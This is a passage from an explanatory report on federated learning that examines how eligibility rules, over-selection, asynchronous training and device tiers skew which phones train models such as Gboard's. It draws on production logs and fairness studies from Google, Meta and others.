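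The language rule has already enrolled phones from outside the intended market. Yang and colleagues found many Indian phones training a model meant for the United States and Canada, because many phones in and around India came set to US English and their owners left the setting unchanged. Google later restricted training of the next-word model to phones located in North America. This makes the training data match the intended market, but if a company then ships the model to every phone set to US English, people in India will use a model they can no longer help train.

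Speakers of smaller languages have a further disadvantage even if their phones pass every check. Google now requires differential privacy for new Gboard language models, which adds enough random noise during training that the model reveals almost nothing about any one user. With fewer phones to average over, the noise obscures more of the patterns they share. Zhang and colleagues say it is hard to keep both quality and strong privacy when the population is small. By February 2023, Google had trained models this way for ten groups of users, including users of British English, Indian English and Norwegian, while Gboard supported more than 600 language varieties. Where other languages already had a federated model, Google was updating it.

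### Signs that the missing phones matter

The best production evidence comes from the search-suggestion project, in which Google trained the model only on phones with at least 2 GB of memory but deployed it to phones with the same language settings regardless of memory. Based on tests on eligible phones during training, the share of suggestions people clicked was expected to rise by 17.40%, but it rose by 14.52% among live users. With a stricter threshold for showing a suggestion, the expected rise was 42.19% and the actual rise was 33.95%.

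Yang and colleagues suggest that the power and network rules, the memory floor and the early closing of rounds could each have contributed. In each case the phones that trained and tested the model would have been better equipped than the phones that later used it. Suppose the model did nothing for the excluded phones and worked as predicted for the rest. The excluded phones would then need to account for about 17% of suggestions to explain the first shortfall, which does not seem absurd. But as Yang and colleagues also mention, behaviour may have changed between training and deployment. The paper does not compare the live gain on phones above and below 2 GB, a comparison that would have done much to settle the question.

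Bonawitz and colleagues proposed a different safeguard. Before launching a model, Google tests it on live users against the existing one, and Bonawitz and colleagues expected this to reveal any harm from biased participation. They had not yet seen a problem, but cautioned that this probably depends on the application and population. The test is much better at catching a model that is worse overall than one that is worse for a minority. Suppose a new model improves some measure by 5% for the 90% of users whose phones can train, and worsens it by 10% for everyone else. The average still rises by 3.5%, so the company launches the model. Similarly, in a simulation in *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026), leaving out low-tier phones cut a fairness score by 16.23% while accuracy barely changed.

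### Why the rules exist, and whether phones have outgrown them

Operators have good reasons for most of these rules. Training uses the processor heavily, drains the battery and moves data over the network, and the resulting model may help the device's owner only slightly. Bonawitz and colleagues say that avoiding harm to user experience, data usage and battery life is possibly the most important requirement. LinkedIn's team worried about app failures and losing users' trust.

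Software is also a problem, because a phone's machine-learning software may be many months older than the version a new task was designed for and lack an operation the task uses. Google rewrites tasks to suit older versions, but Bonawitz and colleagues reported that slightly fewer than one incompatible change every three months needed complex workarounds.

The network rule also spares the people it excludes the cost of contributing. If a company dropped the rule to include poorer users, those who pay by the megabyte would have to pay for the network traffic. The amount would depend on the model. The five models that Wang and colleagues tested at LinkedIn needed between 0.1 and 7.4 MB of network traffic, whereas Google's system handled updates of up to tens of megabytes each.

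Memory is a weaker reason to exclude phones when the model is small. The most demanding of LinkedIn's five models used about 43 MB, roughly 2% of the 2 GB minimum that Gboard sets. Phones need most of their memory for the operating system and other apps, so a margin makes sense, but the model's memory use hardly accounts for the limit. Wang and colleagues recommend relaxing a hardware rule if it makes the model worse for people with older phones, and they see no need to require that phones be charging for smaller models.

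A 2 GB memory minimum probably excludes fewer people now than it did in 2018. *Mobile AI Factory* (2026), which fits language models to particular phones, uses a Redmi 9A with 4 GB as its lowest-memory test phone. However, its choice of test phones does not show which phones people use, and old phones stay in use for years as people resell them or pass them on.

Meanwhile, models have grown. Gboard's next-word model in 2018 took up 1.4 MB after compression. *Mobile AI Factory* budgets 300 MB of working memory for a keyboard language model, which a 4 GB phone can manage, but up to 6,000 MB for an app that gives feedback to English learners. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an offline medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. The smaller version of its language model needs about 1.7 GB and the larger needs 3.3 GB, and Android and the app need another 1.5 to 2 GB. Even the smaller version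 would therefore not fit on a phone that only just met Gboard's old minimum memory requirement.

These are requirements for running a model. Training one normally takes more memory, because the phone must also store intermediate results and the corrections computed from them. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) proposes training large general-purpose models on people's devices, and considers only those that are connected, charging and equipped with AI accelerators (chips specialised for this kind of computation). It also notes that a laptop sold with 32 to 64 GB of memory often has 10 GB or less to spare for training. If on-device training moves towards such models, the hardware rule will exclude many phones that would have passed easily in 2018.

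Google's new system avoids much of this problem because preparing an upload takes far less work than training. So far Google has used it for models of up to 10 million parameters.

### Shared phones and people without one

A federated system treats each phone as one client, so it counts people who share a phone as a single participant. Suppose three members of a family type on the same phone. If the server weights all clients equally, each of them has a third of the influence of someone with their own phone. FedAvg reduces this disadvantage by weighting clients by their number of examples, so each sentence counts the same whoever typed it, but only until the phone reaches a limit on stored data. Limits on how often a phone may take part have a similar effect to equal weighting. Google's older system let a phone train one English model at most once every six days, so the three family members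 would have shared a single training session in that period.

Sharing a phone probably affects eligibility too. A shared phone has less idle time, and whoever controls its settings consents for everyone who uses it. These effects follow from how the systems work, but the operators' papers do not measure them.

People with no phone have an inclusion probability of zero. For a phone keyboard, this does them no direct harm because they don't use it. It could harm them if a company reused the model elsewhere, for example by putting a speech recogniser trained on phones into a public telephone service. It could also affect them when they buy their first phone, because its keyboard will have learned only from people who already had one.

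## What production systems recorded

In 2019, Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published the first detailed figures on which phones take part in a working system. They reported that about 10 million phones a day were active across several apps, with up to 10,000 training at once. In a mostly American population, about four times as many phones took part at the busiest hour as at the quietest. The peak came at night, when phones are more likely to be idle and charging. On average, 6% to 10% of phones dropped out, and the rate was higher by day because owners were more likely to pick up their phones.

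One log covers nearly 1.5 million training sessions.

| What happened to the session | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The server accepted the update | 1,116,401 | 75% |
| The phone finished training, but too late for the round | 327,478 | 22% |
| Something interrupted the phone | 29,771 | 2% |

Eleven times as many phones reported late as were interrupted, so most of the lost updates came from phones that had finished training. Over-selection alone would produce about this much waste, since a server that starts 130 phones but needs only 100 reports turns away 23% of the phones.

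These totals don't show whether the same phones were late every time. If phones were late at random, the delays would waste electricity without biasing the model. Google could have checked, because its logs included the phone model and operating system version, but Bonawitz and colleagues did not publish a breakdown. They did warn that their system might introduce bias by departing from FedAvg's assumption that every device is equally likely to join and complete a round.

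### Day and night populations

The Gboard search-suggestion project shows how the daily cycle changes who trains a model. Yang and colleagues described a set-up in which each round had a target of 100 phones, needed at least 80 to start, and succeeded only if 80% of those reported within two minutes. The server completed rounds quickly around midnight Pacific time but completed almost none around noon, partly because other training jobs were competing for the few phones available.

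The model's error on test phones also rose by day and fell at night. Yang and colleagues attributed this to differences in which phones were available. A phone that needs charging at midday may be old, with a worn battery, and many of the daytime phones were in and around India, where it was evening.

This is a rare production measurement of a gap between two populations, but the gap has two possible explanations. The model may have worked less well on daytime phones because it learned mostly from night-time ones, or the daytime users' clicks may have been harder to predict. If one group clicks on 1% of suggestions and another on 5%, a model that knows only each group's exact click rate has an average loss of 0.06 on the first group and 0.20 on the second, even though it fits both equally well. Training a separate model on daytime phones would have helped to tell these explanations apart,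 since its loss on those phones would be much lower than the shared model's only if the first were right. Yang and colleagues did not report such a test.

Earlier researchers had modelled the daily cycle as an abrupt switch between one population by day and another by night. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Diurnal or Nocturnal?*, instead used a mixture that shifts gradually between the two, and found that this better matched observations from practical systems. They warned that the cycle can make training unstable and the final model worse. But they tested their remedy on public image and text datasets, so their results do not show how much the cycle harms a deployed keyboard.

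The 2019 survey by Avent and colleagues contains conflicting predictions about night-shift workers, and Google's experience offers some evidence for each. Daly and colleagues reported in 2026 that Google's older system was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular times, which supports the prediction that night-shift workers would count for too much. The search-suggestion project fits the opposite prediction, that they would count for too little, because a phone available only around noon could contribute to almost no completed rounds.

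### How asynchronous training keeps slow phones

Huba and colleagues at Meta found that training times for a language model varied by a factor of more than 100 across millions of phones. When their server waited for all 1,000 phones in a round to finish, the round took 21 times as long as the average phone needed to train.

Meta designed its PAPAYA system so that it could also train without rounds. For this, it uses the FedBuff algorithm, which Nguyen, Malik and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation*. The server keeps a fixed number of phones training at once. Whenever one finishes or fails, another downloads the current model and starts. Finished updates go into a buffer, and once $K$ have arrived, the server combines them into a new version of the model. A slow phone doesn't delay the others, so the server can accept its update whenever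 it arrives.

The drawback is staleness. If a phone downloads version 7 and the server produces versions 8 and 9 while the phone is training, the server applies changes computed for version 7 to version 9, so the update has a staleness of 2. With 1,300 phones training at once and $K = 100$, about 1,300 other updates arrive while a phone of average speed is training, so its update is about 13 versions old. A phone that takes ten times as long returns an update about 130 versions old.

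With a larger $K$, updates are less stale, but the server produces new model versions less often. In simulations on two public datasets, Nguyen and colleagues reached their target accuracy fastest with $K = 10$. Huba and colleagues used 100 in most of their production tests, partly because their servers could not store new versions much faster.

PAPAYA weights each update by the number of training examples and by a factor that depends on staleness, so a slow phone's update may be accepted but not have full influence. If that factor halved the weight of very stale updates, the slowest phones would take part as often as they should but have half the effect on the model that they would otherwise have.

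### Meta's experiment on 100 million phones

Huba and colleagues trained a next-word model on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones in three ways. In the first, the server waited for every phone in each round to finish. In the second, it started 30% more phones than it needed and discarded updates from the slowest. In the third, training was asynchronous. Each phone made one pass through its data, for at most four minutes. The team ran every experiment three times, at the same time of day, and averaged the results.

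The table shows the model's perplexity after one million client updates. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The percentiles rank clients by how much data they hold.

| Training method | All clients | 75th percentile | 99th percentile | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, waiting for every phone | 68.38 | 66.64 | 47.82 | 130.60 |
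| Rounds with over-selection | 72.97 | 73.10 | 73.24 | 18.63 |
| Asynchronous | 57.32 | 55.71 | 38.51 | 18.28 |

Over-selection made training about seven times faster, although the figure in the paper's text is ten times. It also raised perplexity by 7% across all clients and by 53% for those with the most data. Asynchronous training was as fast as over-selection and had the lowest perplexity in every column of the paper's table.

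The people who lost most were those with a lot of data, although concern about stragglers usually centres on people with old or cheap phones. A phone with more examples takes longer to train, and Huba and colleagues found a very high correlation between slow phones and phones with many examples. Avent and colleagues predicted in 2019 that heavy users would lose out this way.

The experiment does not show whether over-selection also harmed owners of cheap phones. A phone can be slow because it has an old processor or because its owner types a lot, and Huba and colleagues did not separate the two causes. A cheap phone with little data might finish early enough for the server to keep its update. They reported no results by device tier, income, age or region, so their experiment shows that over-selection can harm an identifiable set of clients, but not that it widens a gap between demographic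 groups.

The over-selected model performed the most evenly of the three, with a perplexity of about 73 in every column. The other two methods served heavy users much better than clients as a whole. Over-selection removed that advantage by making the model worse for heavy users, and it also made the model worse on average. The over-selected model could score well under the definition of fairness that Li and colleagues proposed in 2019, which rewards uniform accuracy. Huba and colleagues nevertheless called the asynchronous model fairer, because it did not discard slow phones and gave their owners better predictions.

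### Which phones the server counted

Huba and colleagues also tested directly whether each method had drawn a representative sample. They treated the clients in the runs that waited for every phone as the true population and compared each method's clients with them using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference, $D$, between two cumulative distributions. $D$ was 0.066 for over-selection, far more than chance would explain, and 0.00088 for asynchronous training, which chance could easily produce.

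The paper does not state whether the test compared training times or numbers of examples. It probably compared numbers of examples, because discarding the slowest 300 of 1,300 phones would remove the longest 23% of training times and push $D$ for training time towards 0.23.

A $D$ of 0.066 means that the share of clients below any given value never differed by more than 6.6 percentage points. The test is insensitive to small groups at the extremes, so a $D$ this small can be consistent with a 53% rise in perplexity. A server could discard every client in the top 1% and change $D$ by only 0.01. A low $D$ therefore offers little protection to a minority group unless someone also examines that group separately.

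The comparison also leaves out the slowest phones. The four-minute limit prevented a phone that needed five minutes from contributing under any of the three methods, including the one that Huba and colleagues used to represent the true population. The test therefore shows only that asynchronous training was representative of phones that met the eligibility rules and finished within four minutes.

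### Separating selection from more frequent updates

Asynchronous training also revises the model more often. If the server combined 1,000 phone updates at a time in the synchronous runs and 100 in the asynchronous one, a million phone updates would produce 1,000 versions of the model with synchronous training and 10,000 with asynchronous training. The asynchronous model's lower perplexity could come from these extra steps as well as from keeping slow phones in training.

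The method that waited for every phone helps to separate the two effects because it avoids over-selection without the extra steps. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so taking its logarithm gives the loss, and differences in loss can be added up. For clients at the 99th percentile, moving from over-selection to asynchronous training lowered the loss by 0.64. Waiting for every phone lowered it by 0.43, about two-thirds as much. For clients as a whole, asynchronous training lowered the loss by 0.24, and waiting lowered it by only 0.07, about a quarter as much. By this calculation, heavy users gained mainly because the server stopped discarding their updates, while most of the average client's gain came from other features of asynchronous training.

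This split is approximate because the runs also differed in length. The over-selected run lasted less than one day, while the run that waited for every phone lasted more than five days. The longer run drew on the day and night populations through several full cycles, which could have changed its result even if over-selection had no effect.

Another comparison by Huba and colleagues avoids this problem. They set $K$ to 1,000 in the asynchronous system, so that it combined as many updates at a time as the synchronous one. After ten hours its training loss was 3.4% lower than with over-selection, and reducing $K$ to 100 lowered it by a further 3.5%. The two systems collected updates at almost the same speed (see the hours in the table), so faster collection cannot explain much of the 3.4% difference. This is good evidence that over-selection hurt the model on average. But Huba and colleagues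 did not publish the corresponding figures for clients with the most data, or for slow phones with little data.

### The claim of 47% better accuracy

Meta presented the results to a wider audience in a blog post, *Making federated learning faster and more scalable* (2022). It reported that predictions on data from slower devices were 47% more accurate with asynchronous training than with synchronous training. Meta did not define "slower devices" or name the measure of accuracy.

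The 47% figure matches a result from the PAPAYA experiment, in which perplexity at the 99th percentile was 73.24 with over-selection and 47% lower, at 38.51, with asynchronous training. If that is the source, the "slower devices" were the phones with the most data, regardless of their hardware. A 47% fall in perplexity does not mean that the model predicts 47% more words correctly. The fall is 19% when asynchronous training is compared with synchronous training that waits for every phone.

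### When slow phones hold different data

In *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*, Hard, Girgis and colleagues at Google (2024) later tested asynchronous training under harsher conditions. They simulated clients with delays modelled on those in real applications. In one set of simulations, slow clients differed from fast ones mainly in how much data they had. In the other, slow clients also had kinds of data that no fast client had. For example, in a test on handwritten characters, 800 of the 3,400 clients held all the examples of the digits 0 to 4 between them, and these clients were about three times slower than the rest.

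Over-selection did little harm in the first set and sometimes improved accuracy. In the second set, it usually reduced accuracy, both overall and on the data that only slow clients held, because the server never used those clients' updates. This agrees with the theoretical result that uneven participation biases a model only if the clients that participate less also have different data.

FedBuff trained quickly on the handwriting test but recognised slow clients' digits poorly, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. It accepted the slow clients' updates but apparently learned little from them because they arrived so late. Huba and colleagues faced shorter delays, since their phones had a four-minute limit. They also used Adam, a server optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Hard and colleagues' standard version of FedBuff did not use Adam, and adding it in the handwriting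 test significantly improved accuracy for slow clients and overall. PAPAYA's results therefore may not apply to phones that report hours late, or to asynchronous systems with a simpler optimiser.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

A 2026 Google report by Daly and colleagues contains the clearest published count of phones that a production system missed. It describes training a Japanese keyboard model on the older system in 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones each over 38 days. During that time, 35.5 million phones were on wi-fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged at least once.

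| What happened to the phone | Phones | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contributed at least once | 8.5 million | 24% |
| Received work but never completed it | 6.5 million | 18% |
| Never received any work | 20.5 million | 58% |

If every round was full, the model received 19.5 million updates, an average of 2.3 from each phone that contributed. With no repeats, the same number of updates could have covered 55% of the available phones. So coverage was low partly because some phones were used several times while others were never used.

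The middle row is more worrying for fairness. Of the 15 million phones that received work, 43% never completed it. If all attempts on all phones were equally likely to fail, the failure rate would have to be at least 43%, because phones with several attempts would be less likely to fail every time. The rate was probably much lower, since only about a quarter of the sessions in Bonawitz and colleagues' 2019 log were late or interrupted, although that log covered a different population. Failures were therefore probably concentrated on certain phones. Daly and colleagues attribute them to interruptions, such as a phone no longer meeting the conditions for training, but do not identify the phone models or owners involved.

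Google's new system, which trains on encrypted uploads, largely solves this problem. Phones rarely failed because of interruptions, and training used every upload equally. However, the system excludes uploads that arrive after training begins. For the Japanese model, Google collected uploads for about six days. A phone that meets the conditions every night would almost certainly be included, but one with a 1-in-14 chance of meeting them each night would have only about a 36% chance of being included.

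Google's report, by Daly and colleagues, does not break down participation within each language by phone model, phone age or location. *Scaling Federated Systems at Meta* (Aketi and Srinivas, 2025) states that Meta has deployed federated technology for internal uses, but gives no participation figures.

Wider coverage has not yet produced a measured improvement for users. Google ran a live test of English models from its new and existing systems, with 3.5 million phones in each arm. Typing speed and how often people changed Gboard's suggestions were about the same in both arms. Google had also tightened the privacy guarantee threefold, which normally reduces accuracy somewhat, so a benefit from wider coverage may have offset that loss. The published results are averages over all the phones in each arm, so they do not show whether the model improved for owners of phones that the older system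 tended to miss.

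## Studies that link device tier to user behaviour

Production records show that some phones contribute less than others, but they don't show whether those phones' owners have different data. If owners of cheap and expensive phones behave alike, leaving the cheap phones out of training makes the model slightly worse for everyone, with little difference between tiers. If they behave differently, the difference between tiers can be large.

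For years, most simulations randomly matched data from a public dataset with a separate list of phone speeds, so slow and fast phones held the same mix of data. Maeng, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Federated Recommendation Learning*, knew of no earlier work on federated learning that had included a link between devices and data, which they named system-induced data heterogeneity. Some researchers still leave it out. Yune, Majeed and Balan (2026), in *Device-Tier Heterogeneity in Federated Health-Risk Scoring*, gave simulated homes one of three tiers of health sensor in fixed proportions, regardless of who lived there. Moayedikia and Troncoso Lora (2026), in *Capacity Confounds and Coverage Guarantees in Adaptive Sub-model Federated Learning*, describe differences in devices and differences in data as "orthogonal".

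### What Meta found in its own data

Maeng and colleagues at Meta used data from a recommender system with billions of users. A recommender predicts whether a person will click on an item, partly from categories such as the kinds of item that person liked before. They picked one category feature known to matter for good recommendations, sorted users' devices into low, mid and high tiers, and counted how often the feature's ten most common values occurred in each tier.

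One value occurred almost entirely on low-tier devices, while another was common on mid- and high-tier devices but very rare on low-tier ones. These differences disappeared when the team shuffled the tiers at random, as earlier simulations had done.

Recommenders are especially vulnerable to this kind of difference because they typically keep a table with one row of numbers for each category value and learn each row from examples that contain that value. If a value occurs almost only on low-tier phones and those phones never take part in training, its row stays close to its random starting point. A larger model would not help, because the examples would still be missing.

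Maeng and colleagues trained a recommendation model on data from all devices and again without data from low-tier devices. They modelled the exclusion on Gboard's rule against phones with less than 2 GB of memory. Excluding low-tier devices reduced accuracy 17.6 times as much for their users as for the average user.

That ratio is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the losses themselves. If average accuracy fell by 0.1%, accuracy for low-tier users fell by 1.76%, which they might not notice; if the average fell by 1%, theirs fell by 17.6%. The ratio does suggest how the loss was distributed across tiers. The average includes low-tier users, so if they supplied 5.7% of the test examples, their loss alone would account for the whole drop in the average. If they supplied more, accuracy for the other tiers combined must have improved.

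The test also does not show why the tiers differ. Meta's users live all over the world, and cheap phones are more common in some countries than in others, so the feature may partly reflect language or location. If so, a model that performs poorly for low-tier users might mainly be performing poorly for users in certain countries. Maeng and colleagues did not compare tiers within a country.

### How RF2 adds the link to public data

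Other researchers cannot repeat the test on Meta's data, so the team released a simulator, RF2, that adds a link between tier and taste to public datasets. It starts with the most popular item and draws three probabilities, one per tier, from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of splitting 1 into random shares:

$$(p_0, p_1, p_2) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(\alpha, \alpha, \alpha).$$

RF2 then randomly assigns each user who clicked the item to a tier according to these probabilities. It repeats this for each next most popular item, assigning only the users who clicked it and do not yet have a tier. To keep the tiers about the same size, it always gives the largest probability to the tier with the fewest users so far.

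Suppose 1,000 people clicked the most popular item, and a random draw splits them among tiers A, B and C in shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The tiers get about 700, 200 and 100 people. Suppose another 1,000 people clicked the second item, and the draw gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The largest share goes to the smallest tier, so about 600 people join tier C, 300 join tier B and 100 join tier A. Tier A now consists mostly of people who clicked the first item, and tier C mostly of people who clicked the second.

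The parameter $\alpha$ sets the strength of the link. At $\alpha = 5000$, each probability is typically within half a percentage point of one third, which is almost the same as random assignment. At $\alpha = 0.005$, nearly all the users who clicked a given item are usually assigned to the same tier.

The device tiers in RF2 are synthetic. Nobody knows what phones these users owned, and "low tier" is a label given to a third of them, who share certain tastes. The simulator can show what happens if tastes differ between tiers by a given amount, but not how much they actually differ.

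### Measuring the gap with MDAC

Maeng and colleagues measured unfairness by the maximum difference in accuracy change, or MDAC. Write $\beta_0^t$ for the model's accuracy on tier $t$ when every device trains in full, and $\beta_p^t$ for its accuracy after the developer adopts a shortcut $p$, such as excluding slow phones. Then

$$\text{MDAC} = \max_{t_i,\,t_j} \left| \frac{\beta_p^{t_i} - \beta_0^{t_i}}{\beta_0^{t_i}} - \frac{\beta_p^{t_j} - \beta_0^{t_j}}{\beta_0^{t_j}} \right|.$$

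If a shortcut lowers accuracy by 10% for the low tier and raises it by 1% for the high tier, MDAC is 11%. A shortcut that lowers accuracy equally for every tier gets a perfect score of 0, however large the loss. A shortcut that preserves an existing gap between tiers also scores 0, because MDAC measures only changes in accuracy.

The team used two public datasets. One records 26 million showings of ads to 1.14 million users of the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The other, MovieLens, holds 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people, and the team treated a five-star rating as a click. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked item above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

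When device tiers were assigned at random on the Taobao data, excluding the low tier gave an MDAC of 1.84% with one recommender model and 1.06% with another. When tier was strongly linked to users' tastes, the MDAC was 29% and 43.7%, respectively. A simulation with random tiers would therefore have understated the unfairness by a factor of about 16 for the first model and 41 for the second.

The high figures are closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what happens in practice. Maeng and colleagues judged that $\alpha = 0.5$ produced differences between tiers similar to those in Meta's data. The figure was 29% at $\alpha = 0.005$ and 22.4% at $\alpha = 0.05$, and both settings assume a stronger link than $\alpha = 0.5$ does.

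| Shortcut (Taobao data, first model) | Random tiers | $\alpha = 0.05$ | $\alpha = 0.005$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude low-tier devices | 1.84% | 22.4% | 29% |
| Train a smaller model on lower tiers | 0.045% | 8.13% | 24.62% |
| Send rounded updates, with a separate sign | 0.044% | 1.41% | 0.78% |

In the second row, low-tier devices trained with a quarter of the model's channels (units within its layers) and mid-tier devices with half. With random tiers, this appeared as fair as sending rounded updates, but with the strongest link it was nearly as unfair as exclusion. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the level that resembled Meta's data, its MDAC was 5.63%, compared with 0.73% for rounding.

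At $\alpha = 0.05$, excluding the low tier reduced overall AUC by only 1.26%, although the gap between tiers was 22.4%. If the overall change is roughly the average of three equal tiers, and the mid and high tiers changed by the same amount, then the low tier lost about 16% and the others gained about 6% each. Overall AUC on this dataset was only 0.597 before the exclusion. If the low tier also started at 0.597, a 16% loss would leave it at about 0.50, and its recommendations would be no better than guesses.

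The effects on MovieLens were about a tenth as large as on Taobao. With the strongest link, MDAC averaged 0.64% across all 14 shortcuts, against 6.67% on Taobao with the same model. Maeng and colleagues suggest that people largely agree on which films are good but differ more in which advertisements they click. This fits the theoretical condition that uneven participation does little harm if groups' data lead the model to the same answers. For the same reason, a developer cannot apply a figure from one product to another.

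### Why rounding hurt owners of better phones

Most shortcuts in the study harmed low-tier users most, but quantisation, which rounds updates coarsely, harmed mid- and high-tier users more. It lets a phone with a slow connection send less data by using fewer bits for each number in its update. With $n$ bits, each number can take one of $2^n$ values. RF2 spaces these values evenly between the smallest and largest numbers in the update and rounds each number at random to one of the two nearest values.

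Suppose a low-tier phone uses two bits for each value in its update, and the values range from −3 to 3. It can send only −3, −1, 1 or 3, so it rounds a change of zero to −1 or 1 at random. Most changes in a recommender's update are close to zero, because one person's data affect few rows of the table. If the phone's owner never sees advertisements for expensive watches, the phone should not change the row for watches, but rounding makes it send a random change to that row. This worsens recommendations for people who do look at watches, and in RF2's linked datasets most of those people belong to other tiers.

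Using one bit for the sign and the rest for the size solves much of this problem, because the phone can then send a value very close to zero. This reduced MDAC by a factor of 4.9 to 5.9 at the coarsest setting, in which low-tier phones had two bits, and by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7 when they had eight bits and ordinary rounding did less harm.

Ordinary rounding was still fairer than exclusion, but less accurate. With four bits for low-tier phones and $\alpha = 0.05$, rounding lowered overall AUC by 2.64% and gave an MDAC of 4.59%. Exclusion lowered AUC by only 1.26%, so a developer who compared only average accuracy would choose it, even though its MDAC was almost five times as high.

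### Phones and movement in a European capital

Zanella, Delgado de Santos and colleagues used real phone models instead of synthetic tiers in *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction*. They obtained anonymised records from a mobile operator in a European capital, covering two weeks in July and August 2024. The records show when a phone switched from one base station to another, which gives a rough trace of its owner's movements. The final dataset covers 53,253 phones of 178 models.

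The team used a clustering algorithm to group the phone models into three tiers by age, price and processor speed. A typical high-tier phone cost nearly six times as much as a typical low-tier one and had four times its processor score.

| | High tier | Mid tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone models | 41 | 38 | 99 |
| Typical age in months | 21 | 37 | 51 |
| Share of phones in the capital, 2024 | 48.5% | 29.4% | 22.1% |
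| Share of phones nationally, 2022 | 16.2% | 43.2% | 40.6% |
| Average entropy of daily movement | 1.742 | 1.568 | 1.437 |
| Average points in a movement trace | 155 | 121 | 99 |

Cheap phones would be far less common among the devices used to train a model in the capital than they are in the country as a whole. Part of the difference may come from the two-year gap between the counts, or from the way Zanella and colleagues regrouped the phones for the national figures. They describe the tier shares as stable from 2022 to 2024, but they cannot establish that by comparing the whole country in one year with its capital in another.

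They measured movement in two ways. Entropy captures how evenly a person's time is spread over places. If $p_j$ is the share of time in the $j$th square of a 500-metre grid, entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j .$$

Someone who divides the day equally between two squares has an entropy of 0.69, and someone who divides it equally between six has 1.79. The high tier's average of 1.742 corresponds to about 5.7 equally visited squares, and the low tier's 1.437 to about 4.2. The radius of gyration measures how far a person typically is from the centre of the day's movements. Based on the team's fitted curves, the average radius was about 36% larger in the high tier.

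When the team ranked the phone models by capability and by how much their owners moved, the rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.76 for entropy and 0.77 for the radius of gyration. But these correlations use the median for each model's owners, which removes most of the variation between people. Under the fitted curves for entropy, a randomly chosen high-tier value exceeds a randomly chosen low-tier one only about 58% of the time. Tier therefore predicts the average movement of a model's owners well but any one owner's movement poorly.

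Entropy also fell more on Sundays for low- and mid-tier phones, by up to 22% from its weekly peak, compared with 13% for high-tier phones. Age may explain some of the difference between tiers, since owners of a few mid-priced models marketed to young people moved as much as owners of expensive phones.

### A small link to deprivation

Zanella and colleagues also examined whether tier reflects wealth. They assumed each owner lived in the square where the phone spent most of the night, and looked up the neighbourhood's rank on an official deprivation index, which combines income, employment, health and other measures. Owners of low-tier phones were more likely to live in deprived neighbourhoods than owners of other phones.

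The link between device tier and area deprivation is statistically significant but small. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic $D$ was 0.03 between high and mid tiers, 0.03 between high and low, and 0.05 between mid and low. So whatever cutoff defines a deprived area, the shares of mid- and low-tier owners living in one differ by at most 5 percentage points. With this many phones, any $D$ above about 0.017 between those two tiers would be significant at the 5% level.

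Low-tier owners also differ more from mid-tier owners than from high-tier ones, which suggests that mid-tier owners, rather than high-tier owners, live in the least deprived areas. Equalising a model's accuracy across device tiers would therefore do little by itself to equalise it across rich and poor neighbourhoods in this city. Phone tier may be linked more strongly to income than to neighbourhood deprivation, since rich and poor people can live in the same neighbourhood. The link to income may also be stronger across a whole country than within its capital.

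### Training on different mixes of phones

Zanella and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict where a phone would go next. They simulated three clients, or silos, each representing a part of the operator's network that holds data from many phones. Training ran on servers, so no phone dropped out because it was too slow or lost its connection. The experiment tests the effect of the mix of phones in the data, but not how federated learning on real phones would produce that mix.

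The researchers varied the mix of device tiers in each silo. In the baseline, every silo had the natural mix, with nearly half its phones in the high tier. In the balanced version, each tier supplied a third of the phones in every silo. In the mildly tiered version, 70% of each silo's phones came from one tier, and in the fully tiered version all of them did. Another version left out low-tier phones.

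To measure fairness, the team ranked the prediction errors from smallest to largest and tested whether the tiers had different ranks. From the test statistic $H$ (not the entropy above), one gets an effect size

$$\epsilon^2 = \frac{H}{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of errors. It is 0 if knowing the tier says nothing about the error and 1 if tier accounts for all the variation in the ranks. The reported change in fairness is the percentage by which $\epsilon^2$ falls from the baseline, so +34.49% means that it fell by about a third.

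| Mix of phones in the silos | Mean error, FedAvg | Change in fairness, FedAvg | Mean error, FedProx | Change in fairness, FedProx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 737 m | Baseline | 730 m | +21.46% |
| Balanced | 731 m | +34.49% | 726 m | +19.94% |
| Low tier excluded | 738 m | −16.23% | 737 m | +4.04% |
| Mildly tiered | 742 m | −48.32% | 741 m | −20.58% |
| Fully tiered | 753 m | −36.99% | 750 m | −0.99% |

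Balancing the tiers improved fairness the most, but the mean error fell only from 737 to 731 metres, and the median error rose from 308 to 313 metres. A developer who tracked only the mean error would have had little reason to prefer the balanced mix.

Part of the benefit probably comes from how much data each tier supplies. The team cut each trace into pieces of 20 points and discarded any leftover points, so an average high-tier trace gives seven training examples and an average low-tier trace gives four. On these averages, low-tier phones supply about 15% of the examples in the natural mix, though they are 22% of the phones. In a balanced mix they supply about 24%, still under a third.

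Silos that specialise in one tier were less fair, although prior work had found that grouping people with similar movement patterns helped. Zanella and colleagues suggest that silos with different data pull the shared model in conflicting directions. This explains why both tiered versions did worse than the baseline, but it doesn't explain as easily why the mildly tiered version was less fair than the fully tiered one. The paper gives a single result for each version, with no range over repeated runs, so the difference between the two tiered versions could be due to chance.

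These percentages also describe changes in an effect size, $\epsilon^2$, that may have been small to begin with. The paper does not report $\epsilon^2$ itself, but its comparisons between pairs of tiers imply an $H$ of roughly 137 for the baseline, assuming that the test phones had the natural mix. If each of the 53,253 phones contributed one error, tier would explain about 0.3% of the variation in the ranks, and less if each contributed several. Balancing narrowed the gap between tiers but did not close it, since every difference remained statistically significant.

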